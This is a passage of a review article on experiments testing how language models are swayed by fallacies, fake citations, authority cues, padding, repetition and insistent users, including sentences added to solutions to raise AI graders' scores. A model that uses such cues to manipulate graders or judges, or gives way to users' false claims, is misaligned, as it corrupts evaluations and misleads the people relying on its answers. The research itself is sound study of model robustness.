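Some models' resistance depended heavily on the type of fallacy. The largest Llama model resisted 93% of circular arguments but only 29% of equivocations, which shift the meaning of a word partway through. In one transcript, a persuader told Llama-3.1-70B that Brazil had hosted the 2022 World Cup because it supplied the tournament's spirit, then because it supplied the most players, and finally because a Brazilian network held streaming rights. The model twice replied that hosting literally means staging the event. After the last message, it called the persuader a master of "semantic pivots", conceded that Brazil was a host "in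 a sense", and chose Brazil over Qatar when asked again. A test of whether models can spot fallacies would have missed this failure, because the model identified the fallacy and still changed its answer.

LoFa also can't separate the effect of bad logic from that of false evidence, because its pipeline gave the writers forged facts as well as real ones. In the oxygen example, an invented geologist claims that silicon makes up 62% of the crust's mass. If that were true, silicon would be the crust's most abundant element. A listener persuaded by this message has accepted a false premise but drawn a valid inference from it.

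The type of fallacy is also a poor guide to how persuasive an argument will be. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the arguments instead of DeepSeek-R1, using the same list of fallacies, the three listeners they retested resisted 3 to 12 percentage points more often. LoFa also includes no well-reasoned arguments, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score.

### One wrong answer in four presentations

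Hao and colleagues came closer to isolating the reasoning by keeping the wrong answer fixed and changing only what came with it. They took 500 cases from 100 exam questions. In each case the listener saw a correct answer labelled as its own earlier one, followed by a message from a single peer that favoured a particular wrong answer. The message took one of four forms:

- **Answer only.** The peer names the wrong answer.
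- **Assertion.** The peer says that this answer is correct.
- **Generic text.** The peer adds paragraphs that would fit any question, for instance that "there is no clear reason to exclude" the option.
- **Plausible rationale.** The peer gives a mistaken explanation that deals with the question itself.

One rationale concerned a finance question about GARCH, a standard model of how price volatility changes over time. It included the correct point that the model captures runs of volatile days, but also the false claim that the basic version captures the tendency of price falls to cause more volatility than price rises. The error was easy to miss because much of the rationale was true and relevant.

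The table shows how often each listener adopted the wrong answer.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer no more often when told it was correct than when the answer was only named. Empty prose raised adoption by 13 points, which seems to be a response to the form of an argument without its content. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 12 points less likely to adopt the answer with the same prose than with the assertion that it was correct, perhaps because the prose exposed the lack of a reason. The prose made little difference to Qwen3-Plus. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often with a plausible rationale than with empty prose, by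 9 points for GPT-4o, 25 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18 for Qwen3-Plus.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Hao and colleagues drew the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already given up a right answer after reading other copies' reasoning, so it was bound to look easy to persuade. The "earlier answer" in the prompt matched GPT-4o's actual earlier answer in only 253 of the 500 cases, and in another 193 GPT-4o had originally given the answer that the peer now proposed. This probably explains much of the 64% adoption with no argument. The other two models were tested on cases chosen for GPT-4o's weaknesses, so their lower rates don't prove that they are harder to persuade in general.

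The messages also differed in length. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the plausible rationale was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. Length alone can't explain DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results, because its adoption rate fell from the assertion to the generic text and then rose with the plausible rationale. Length could account for part of both increases in GPT-4o's adoption rate.

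Further runs on GPT-4o suggest that the increase from a plausible rationale is more reliable than the increase from generic text. In a run on 145 of the cases, generic text beat the assertion by only 2 points, which could be due to chance, while the plausible rationale beat generic text by 22. In another version with 500 cases and different messages, generic text beat the bare answer by 2 points and the rationale added 12 more. The effect of generic text therefore depends on the wording and the model, but a plausible rationale has an effect every time.

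All four messages belong in one cell of the crossed design, since each supports a false conclusion without giving a good reason for it. The experiment shows that listeners take in an explanation's content about the question, but it doesn't show that they check whether that content is correct. A listener that had found the mistake in the rationale would have had no reason to prefer it to generic text.

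### Bad reasons for a right answer

Kim and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o covers cases where the conclusion is true. GPT-4o scored 54% on school mathematics problems when given faulty solutions that ended in the right answer, and 97% when given solutions with correct working. A model that just copied the final line would have scored the same on both. GPT-4o evidently used the working, and faulty working often led it to a wrong answer even though the solution ended in the right one. GPT-3.5 came much closer to copying, scoring 84% with faulty working and 95% with correct working.

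GPT-4o's stated confidence shows the same sensitivity. It averaged 92% with no solution, 83% with faulty working and 99% with correct working. The drop with faulty working is a sensible response to poor evidence, although faulty working also raised accuracy.

In the science questions, the unreliable evidence was a guess or a vague memory that happened to be right. GPT-3.5 answered 85% correctly with this kind of evidence and 84% with a genuine supporting passage, against 67% with neither. Its stated confidence was lower with the weaker evidence (84%, against 94% with the genuine passage), but it followed that evidence about as often. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues varied the source of the evidence, both models stated more confidence if it came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, but they didn't answer more accurately.

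Irrelevant evidence did the most harm when it looked relevant. Passages meant for other science questions cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 53%, below its 57% with passages that contradicted the facts. A mathematics solution, which did not resemble an answer to the question, left accuracy and confidence closer to their levels with no evidence.

### Logic and plausibility

Formal logic can fill the hard cell, because an argument can be valid without being sound. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid in traditional logic, despite its false premise and absurd conclusion. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models to judge the validity of 1,280 three-line arguments of this sort, covering every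 combination of valid or invalid argument and true or false conclusion. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Argument | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, it was almost perfectly accurate if the truth or falsity of the conclusion suggested the correct verdict, and about 35 points less accurate if it suggested the wrong one. Reasoning step by step reduced that gap to 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason, the gap fell from 21 points to 1. An experiment with only the first and last rows would have found almost no errors and missed the bias.

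The confusion between truth and validity also appears in models' internal activity. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differed between when it labeled a statement true and when it labeled one false. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it assessed an argument could change whether it labeled the argument valid. The model seems to represent truth and validity in partly the same way.

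Step-by-step prompting may also help models resist persuasion, though the evidence is weaker. It raised GPT-4's resistance to most of LoFa's fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions. But the model was still instructed not to explain its final answer, so it is unclear how much it reasoned at that step.

A model can also be good at formal logic and still judge arguments poorly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares models on formally valid arguments that people find unacceptable, and on invalid arguments that people accept. A classic example of the first kind is Ross's paradox, in which "you ought to post the letter" implies "you ought to post the letter or burn it". On arguments like these, models trained to reason often matched everyday judgements less well than ordinary models from the same base that wrote out their steps. Training that makes a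 model stricter about validity may therefore not make it a better judge of the informal arguments people use.

Models can thus distinguish good reasoning from bad to some extent, at least in mathematics and formal logic and when they have room to work through the steps. The persuasion experiments don't establish that this ability protects a listener, because none of them compares good and bad reasoning for the same false answer. They do show that plausible mistakes often persuade. A future experiment could make the missing comparison by using arguments about an invented subject, such as a fictional game, which the listener knows only from a rulebook with one rule left out. The listener couldn't reject a conclusion from memory, and the experimenter could vary the reasoning while keeping the false answer and the length of the argument the same.

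## Testing authority, citations, length and style

To test whether a surface cue persuades a model, an experimenter changes only the cue and keeps the claim and reasons fixed. The cue has an effect if the model's answers or scores change more than they do when the experimenter repeats the original prompt.

Changing only the cue is difficult. Take the argument "The footbridge should close, because inspectors found cracks in two of its eight cables." Putting "A professor of engineering writes:" in front adds authority but no new fact about the bridge. A model asked to make the argument sound more authoritative might instead write: "A professor of engineering who has monitored the footbridge for ten years warns that it should close, because inspectors found deep cracks in two of its eight cables." The ten years of monitoring and the depth of the cracks are new reasons to close the bridge. If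 this version persuades more listeners, those reasons may explain the whole difference, rather than the professor's title.

The experimenter should again compare the cue with neutral text of similar length, such as "This note is on page 12 of the file:", and should attach the cue to the better argument in some trials and to the worse one in others. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models that judge which of two answers is better, including "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and fell to 41% when the better answer had one. The citation made the decision models less likely to choose an answer, so a test that put citations only on worse answers would have made them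 look like better judges.

### Which web passages models followed

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is one of the earlier studies on this topic. It collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and passages from real web pages arguing for each answer. The researchers showed five models, including LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, one passage from each side and told them to answer from those passages alone. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings, counting both orders, in which the model's answer agreed with it.

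Relevance predicted the win rate best. For every model except GPT-4, passages more similar in content to the question, by an automatic measure, won clearly more often. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not predict the win rate, and positive sentiment had at most a small effect.

Wan and colleagues then edited the passages and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the text sound more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Opening the passage by stating that it was about the question raised the win rate substantially. This statement added no evidence, so even relevance can work as a surface cue. It is still sensible to prefer relevant passages, since they are more likely to contain evidence on the question.

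The result for the opening line is more reliable than the results for style. A model wrote the style edits, and some, such as the one for technical language, changed the whole passage. A rewrite's tone could make it more persuasive while the loss of a useful fact made it equally less so, and the two effects would cancel out and look like no effect.

The models also couldn't report how much a passage influenced them. When asked to rate a single passage's convincingness on a five-point scale, they gave ratings that had little relation to the win rates. Experimenters therefore have to measure how an argument affects a model's answers instead of asking the model how convincing the argument is.

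### Named sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated authority more cleanly. They showed 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were plausible. Because the subjects were fictional, the models had no prior knowledge to draw on, and because the facts were in tables, writing style couldn't matter. The score for a source was the change in the probability of an answer when the experimenters added the names of the sources:

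source preference = P(answer, with sources named) − P(answer, with no sources named)

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source available. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had an advantage. An academic title before a person's name had only a weak effect.

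Much of this is reasonable. When the question was about a person, the government source could be a civil registry, which records births and marriages and so is better evidence than a stranger's claim. The models behaved less sensibly when no sources were named and nothing favoured either table. In a separate run that offered "Can't be answered" as an option, the three OLMo-2 models gave it a probability of 1% or less, while Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59%.

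### Citations on true and false claims

A citation is a more specific cue than a source's name because it points to a document that someone could check. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, which pairs both true and false claims with real and invented citations, and also presents every claim without a citation. Its 220,564 prompts cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and contain no argument beyond the claim and its source.

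The study's main measure is the "hallucination rate", the share of a model's replies, excluding refusals, that a second model, Qwen3-8B, labelled as hallucinated. Qwen3-8B was given details of the citation and whether the claim was true. Its labels agreed well with people's on a sample of 1,500 replies. The rate does not measure how often a citation persuaded the model being tested. A single yes-or-no label may also combine different errors, such as denying a true claim and accepting it while vouching for an invented paper.

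Invented citations raised the rate on true claims in all seven models. The increase was 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2 (from 13% to 16%), 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 32% to 47%) and 20 for GPT-5.4 mini (from 18% to 37%). Llama-3.1-8B had the largest increase, at 22 points. Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models, so the effect was not limited to invented citations.

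Khurana and colleagues attribute these errors to pressure from authority, but doubt explains the pattern better in three of the models. Invented citations raised the error rates of Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on true claims and lowered them on false claims, by 7 points for Claude and 14 for Llama. A model that simply deferred to citations should do the opposite, whereas a model that treats a citation as suspicious will reject more claims of both kinds. Doubt doesn't explain the results for the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, which made more errors on false claims as well, by up to 5 points.

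The results by subject also suggest that odd citations raise the rate. For true general-knowledge claims with invented citations, it reached 78% for Llama and 77% for Claude. These claims came from Wikipedia, and even their "real" citations were borrowed from papers in the other three fields, so those citations didn't support the claims. Legal claims had the smallest increases. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rate on legal claims was 7% with a legal citation and 36% with a citation from another field.

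Journal prestige made almost no difference. Khurana and colleagues sorted journals into four tiers, and the rates for invented citations differed between tiers by 0.5 to 3.7 points, with no steady rise or fall in any model. The citation's format mattered more. Citations that opened with "According to" and the source were usually among the riskiest, while those that gave only an author and a year were the safest in six of the seven models.

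Citations also affect which of two answers a model judges better, and the direction depends on the model. Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to an answer and used seven chat models as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, chose the answer with the citation more often, by 12 points if it was the worse of the two and 6 points if it was the better. GPT-4o chose it 13 or 14 points less often. The other five judges, all from 2026 and including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, chose the better answer 32 to 39 points less often when it had the citation.

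The newer judges may have been right to penalize the citations, because a fake quotation makes an answer worse. One citation was an invented remark by Nelson Mandela, used to support an answer about the last step in a young bird's development. Only a test with real and relevant citations could show whether these judges penalize citations in general or just fabricated ones.

### Persuading a model that grades

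A grader usually sees one answer and gives it a score, so even a small effect can show in the result. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to score faulty solutions to mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to university level, on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT-4o had written the solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation, and people had checked them. The researchers then added a persuasive sentence to each solution without changing the mathematics.

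They used seven techniques. The table below covers four of the 14 graders: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each technique has 24 results, one for each grader on each of six problem sets, and the last column averages the published changes over all 24.

| Technique | What the added sentence did | Score rose in | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Said the method matched reasoning the grader had supported before | 22 of 24 | +3.2% |
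| Reciprocity | Asked the grader to reward the effort behind the solution | 23 of 24 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Said a model that values logic would naturally agree | 20 of 24 | +1.8% |
| Authority | Said a mathematics expert had checked the solution | 18 of 24 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praised the grader's expertise | 16 of 24 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Said about 93% of people agreed | 11 of 24 | −0.7% |
| Pity | Pleaded difficult circumstances | 7 of 24 | −1.0% |

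A claim that an expert has checked the work would be good evidence if it were true, but anyone submitting a solution can easily add such a claim, so it shouldn't affect the score.

Hwang and colleagues report larger averages because they include only the cases in which the score rose. By that measure, claiming a majority raised scores by 1.4%, although it lowered them on average across all 24 results. The largest increase among the four graders was 8%, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on one set of problems rising from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. Most increases were much smaller. For example, the consistency sentence raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's scores on the same set from 3.53 to 3.59.

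GPT-4o was harder to persuade than that summary suggests, as its score rose in only 14 of its 42 results. The sentence about the expert lowered its score on five of the six problem sets, and the claimed majority lowered it on all six. Appeals to consistency and effort could still sway the model.

Like the careless rewrite of the footbridge argument, the pity sentence changes more than one thing. The published example admits that the solution may have limitations before it mentions the hardship, so a grader that lowers its score may be responding to the admission. The main comparison was also with the solution alone, rather than the solution plus a neutral sentence, so part of any change in score may come from adding text.

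Larger models were not reliably harder to influence. Scores rose in more cases for Llama-3.1-70B than for the 8-billion-parameter version, and in more cases for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini. These counts are crude because they treat an increase of a hundredth of a point the same as an increase of a third of a point.

The effect persisted in direct comparisons between solutions, though only one grader was tested this way. Qwen2.5-14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, with ties allowed. Adding the consistency sentence to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. Most of this net gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the other solution's share of wins barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%.

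### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

The wording of a claim can also affect how persuasive it is. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 versions of each of 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France. The versions vary in sentence form, source, certainty and tone, and none gives a reason for the claim. They tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters but excluded two from the analysis because those models knew too few of the facts.

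After each claim, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. It counted as accepting the claim only if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and as keeping its own answer only if it did the reverse. Asking both ways guards against a model that tends to say no to everything. Du and colleagues used only facts that the model got right without the claim, and calculated

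context-following rate = claims accepted ÷ (claims accepted + own answers kept)

On average across the models, six ways of stating the claim ranked above chance: speaking as if to a child, giving a command ("Remember that..."), using formal language, citing an authority, asking the model to suppose the claim, and making an emotional appeal. Four ranked below chance: counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged claims and questions.

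Several of these differences come mainly from changes in what the speaker asserted, rather than in style. "London might be the capital of France" is a weaker claim than "London is the capital of France", and a listener should give it less weight. A speaker who says "My brother believes" makes no claim of their own about London. A model that says yes after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may be answering within the supposition, as a person would. The advantage of formal language is harder to justify, because formality doesn't make a claim about a capital city more likely to be true.

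Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models generally accepted fewer of the false claims than smaller ones. The chat versions of Qwen3 accepted them at a high rate at every size. Tuning a model to follow instructions usually made it accept fewer, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B accepted claims 18% more often than the untuned one.

### Longer answers

Early studies found that model judges preferred longer answers, and this became one of the best-known criticisms of using them. The finding is hard to interpret because longer answers often contain more information. In ordinary pairs from a benchmark called LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer about as often as people did (55% against 56%). In pairs designed to mislead, it preferred the longer answer about three times as often as people did (40% against 13%).

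Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, who report these figures, explain why collecting more verdicts doesn't settle whether a judge is biased. A standard model of pairwise judging is

log odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + k

Here length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's preference for length, and k is the advantage of appearing first. Suppose k is 0 and a long answer beats a short one with log odds of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 with c equal to 0, or the two may be equally good with c equal to 1.

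Comparing long answers with other answers can't separate their quality from c, the bonus the formula gives them for length. If we raise the estimated quality of every long answer by some amount and lower c by the same amount, the formula predicts exactly the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many comparisons and learned nothing more about c. For the same reason, statistical corrections for length can remove credit for real quality along with the bias.

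The single-cue test solves the problem. If the judge compares a short and a long version of the same content, the quality terms are equal and cancel out, leaving only c and k. Showing the pair in both orders then separates c from k.

Whether length helps depends on what makes the text longer. In pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the version with added authoritative-sounding clauses every time, but it penalised obvious filler. When Lukassen and colleagues padded answers with redundant sentences, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the padded answer 9 to 13 points more often, while GPT-4o's choices hardly changed. The five 2026 judges chose the better answer 10 to 19 points less often once it was padded. Padding the worse answer barely changed their choices, but they already rejected that answer nearly every time.

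*Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that the direction of the length preference varies between model families. Three judges favoured expanded answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the short version had lost real content, all of them usually picked the complete one, with accuracy between 88% and 100%.

Length bias has weakened in the strongest models. Xu and colleagues had 15 judges rank sets of 30 answers. Each set contained five fully correct answers, and wordiness was unrelated to correctness. Five cheaper judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, placed between 50% and 80% of the correct answers in their top five. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 placed all of them there, but GPT-5.1 ranked only three sets and Claude Opus 4.8 only one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested,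 about a tenth of what studies of 2023-era models found. It used a single scoring guide and one definition of length, so a different kind of elaboration might still raise scores.

### Why the findings on style differ

A cue has the most influence when little else separates the options. Lukassen and colleagues showed this with decision models that report probabilities. Across most of the cues, adding the cue flipped 30% of the verdicts the models had given with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

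This explains much of the apparent conflict. The passages that Wan and colleagues used averaged 365 words and were full of evidence, so a few added references could make little difference. Du and colleagues gave the models only an assertion, so the models had only its wording to respond to. A rival argument can weaken a cue's effect, but only if it contains information that gives the model a reason to choose differently. The rival tables in *Whose Facts Win?* were equally plausible, so naming their sources could decide the answer.

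Whether style is a distraction also depends on the task. Tone is irrelevant to whether a mathematical solution is correct, but it does affect which of two correct explanations is better, the question Lukassen and colleagues asked when they tested emotional tone. Rewriting the better explanation in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered its share of the 2026 judges' votes by 55 to 77 points. But that explanation had been better mainly because it was clearer, and the rewrites often made it less clear. One angry version began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which few readers would find helpful, so these judges may have been assessing the explanations correctly.

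Differences between generations of models explain most of the remaining variation in results. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher scores to solutions that an expert had supposedly checked, and it favoured answers with invented citations. GPT-4o usually gave lower scores to solutions with the same expert claim, and it disfavoured answers with invented citations. Each model behaved consistently across two studies with different tasks. Because authority affected the two models in opposite ways, averaging their results would wrongly suggest that it hardly matters.

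## Testing repetition, persistence and majorities

Studies use the word "repetition" for situations that provide different amounts of evidence. Suppose a model would answer that a museum opens on Mondays, but the claim that it is closed that day appears three times in the model's context. A leaflet might print the claim three times, one user might insist on it in three messages, or three people might each make it.

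Under Bayes' rule, a statement counts as evidence only to the extent that it adds information to earlier statements. The leaflet's author would repeat the line whether or not the museum was closed, so the second and third printings have a likelihood ratio of 1. Rewording the line doesn't change that, because the same author is still making the same claim.

A user's insistence can add a little evidence that the user is right. Someone who checks the opening hours after reading the model's objection is more likely to insist if the museum is closed. If users insist 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong, a second message has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In most experiments a script sends the second message either way, so the true ratio is 1, but nothing in the model's input shows this.

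Agreement between people can add much more, depending on how often they copy each other. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each source is right with probability p. If the second source copies the first with probability c, and otherwise answers independently, its agreement has

likelihood ratio = [c + (1 − c) × p] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

Even partial copying removes much of the value of a second opinion. In the earlier example, a listener gives an answer a 20% chance and then hears it from two sources that are each right three times in four. If the second source copies half the time, its ratio falls from 3 to 1.4, and the listener should end up at 51% instead of 69%.

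### One claim several times in a text

In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of repeated text on six models that are now old. They recorded each model's own answer to a question, such as how many episodes a television season had, and then wrote a sentence giving a different answer. They showed the model that sentence once, in identical copies, or together with paraphrases, and asked it to choose between its own answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

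The table shows how often each model chose the new answer on Natural Questions, a set of questions about mostly well-known subjects.

| Listener | One sentence | Three identical copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 81% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56% | 88% | 93% |

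The two LLaMA2 models accepted almost everything the first time, so repetition could change little. GPT-3.5 had room to accept more, but repetition had no effect on it. GPT-4, LLaMA3.2-3B and Claude 3.5 accepted much more after repetition, although the copies added no new information. Claude 3.5 had kept its own answer only 2% of the time after one sentence, so most of its change came from "uncertain" answers, which fell from 42% to 12%.

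Paraphrases were more persuasive than identical copies for all six models. One possible reason is that different wordings look more like different sources, but the experiment didn't test this. For GPT-4, identical copies were more persuasive than added detail. Three sentences that gave the new answer along with invented details, such as the title and date of the first episode, persuaded it 59% of the time, on a slightly smaller set of questions.

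Li and colleagues count a switch to the new answer as a success, because they are interested in systems that look up documents to correct a model's outdated knowledge. That behaviour would also help anyone who planted the same falsehood in several documents.

Li and colleagues found that all six models kept their own answer more often on questions that they answered the same way across seven rewordings. Laustsen and colleagues compared different models and found that those with the most consistent answers were, if anything, easier to persuade. The two results don't contradict each other, because Li and colleagues compared questions put to the same model.

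### Whether repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Familiarity can also make something seem more important or more pleasant, which is called the mere exposure effect. Either effect could raise a truth rating, so a test also has to collect other ratings, such as importance.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, September 2026) tested repetition on four small models. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated post and three claims it had never seen on a scale from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, depending on the run. The experiment used 100 claims and collected 336,000 ratings.

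The table shows how much higher the models rated a claim when it had appeared in the feeds.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows the illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, and that Qwen shows the mere exposure effect, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change significantly, and it rated the repeated posts as less interesting. An earlier test by Griffin and colleagues (2023) found that only truth ratings rose in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model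 that is no longer available, but that result doesn't carry over to models in general.

Repetition raised truth ratings as much for Qwen as for Gemma, so the distinction concerns the cause of the rise. Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose by more than half a point, so general familiarity probably explains part of the rise in its truth ratings too.

The claims that seemed least true gained the most. For Gemma, at the more random of two settings, the fitted relation was roughly

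rating after the feeds = r + 0.87 − 0.37 × (r − 4)

where r is the rating of the same claim when unseen. A claim that Gemma would have rated 2 rose to 3.6, while one that it would have rated 6 rose only to 6.1.

But the experiment compares only five appearances of a claim with none, so one appearance might have had the same effect as five. The model had also chosen whether to comment on or share the repeated post, and those reactions were still in its context when it gave its rating. It may have been rating as it thought a social media user would.

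### A user who keeps insisting

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues' October 2026 experiment in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* tested whether an insistent user gains anything by adding arguments. Eight models answered a question and then faced three messages favouring a particular answer. The messages grew more direct, starting with lines such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". They were the same in all 13 versions of the conversation, and only what came before them changed.

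One version contained nothing else and served as the baseline. Eight versions opened each message with a fallacy:

- an appeal to authority
- an appeal to popularity
- a false choice between two options
- an appeal to consequences
- a loaded presupposition
- an appeal to effort already spent
- an invented history
- authority and a false choice together

The other four opened with an emotion: joy, despair, a change from joy to despair, or a change from anxiety to relief.

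Neither fallacies nor emotional openings helped. Plain repetition led the models to adopt the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations, against 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional openings. When Yang and colleagues compared the same model on the same question, fallacies lowered adoption by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 5.1) and emotional openings lowered it by 3.2 (1.9 to 4.6). Perhaps a poor reason draws attention to the lack of a good one, as generic text may have done for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

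All the added reasons were bad, so the result doesn't mean that models ignore reasons. On questions with an answer key, the user's answer was also always wrong, so there was no penalty for a model that never changed its answer.

The type of question mattered far more than the wording of the push. Removing question type from the statistical model reduced its explanatory power 54 times as much as removing wording did. The language models gave way in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 77% of those about personal choices, such as decisions about one's own wellbeing, where giving way isn't necessarily a mistake. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted it and 48% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

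Much of the yielding on hard puzzles could be reasonable, because a model that has no answer of its own has little basis for disputing a confident user's. With reasoning switched off, the models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about difficult puzzles they couldn't solve, compared with 3.5% for difficult puzzles they could solve. When Yang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reason at full length, both models solved nearly all the puzzles they could finish within the length limit, and neither adopted a wrong answer on any of them.

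Persistence also had little effect. Of the adoptions that lasted to the end of the conversation, 84% began after the first push, 9% after the second and 7% after the third. As a share of all conversations, that is about 11% for the first push and about 1% for each later one. Bayes' rule would also give most weight to the first message, because the model learns from it that the user disagrees. But the later pushes were also less likely to succeed because the easiest conversations to win were already over.

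*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in older models using a test called DuET-PD. After a model answered a question, it received three messages supporting a wrong answer if it had been right, or the right answer if it had been wrong. The first message changed the most answers, though weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B kept changing theirs after later messages. Each message began by stating what "the correct answer" was. The baseline version contained only that statement, and six other versions added an appeal.

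The table gives the rates after three messages, averaged over exam questions from MMLU-Pro and safety questions from SALAD-Bench. Harmful changes include any move to a wrong answer.

| What followed the assertion | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini: beneficial | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini: harmful | Seven open models: beneficial | Seven open models: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1% | 32.2% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
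| Evidence | 85.8% | 40.9% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Logical argument | 85.4% | 40.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| Authoritative institution | 84.2% | 40.2% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| Expert | 82.0% | 38.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Positive emotion | 79.6% | 34.1% | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| Negative emotion | 80.9% | 34.7% | 81.2% | 65.9% |

Elaboration either made no difference to the open models or made them harder to persuade. It moved the two OpenAI models, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that stronger models can engage with the substance of an argument, but it moved them almost equally toward right and wrong answers. Their selectivity was between 44 and 46 points in every row, including the one with no argument.

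After three misleading messages, GPT-4o kept 49% of its correct answers on MMLU-Pro, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 3%. Tan and colleagues write that GPT-4o kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases. That figure, the paper's best known, is actually its accuracy over all the questions, including the 44% it had got wrong before the messages.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a much longer test. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. Over all 50 turns, it affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its replies, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.08% (four of 5,000) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

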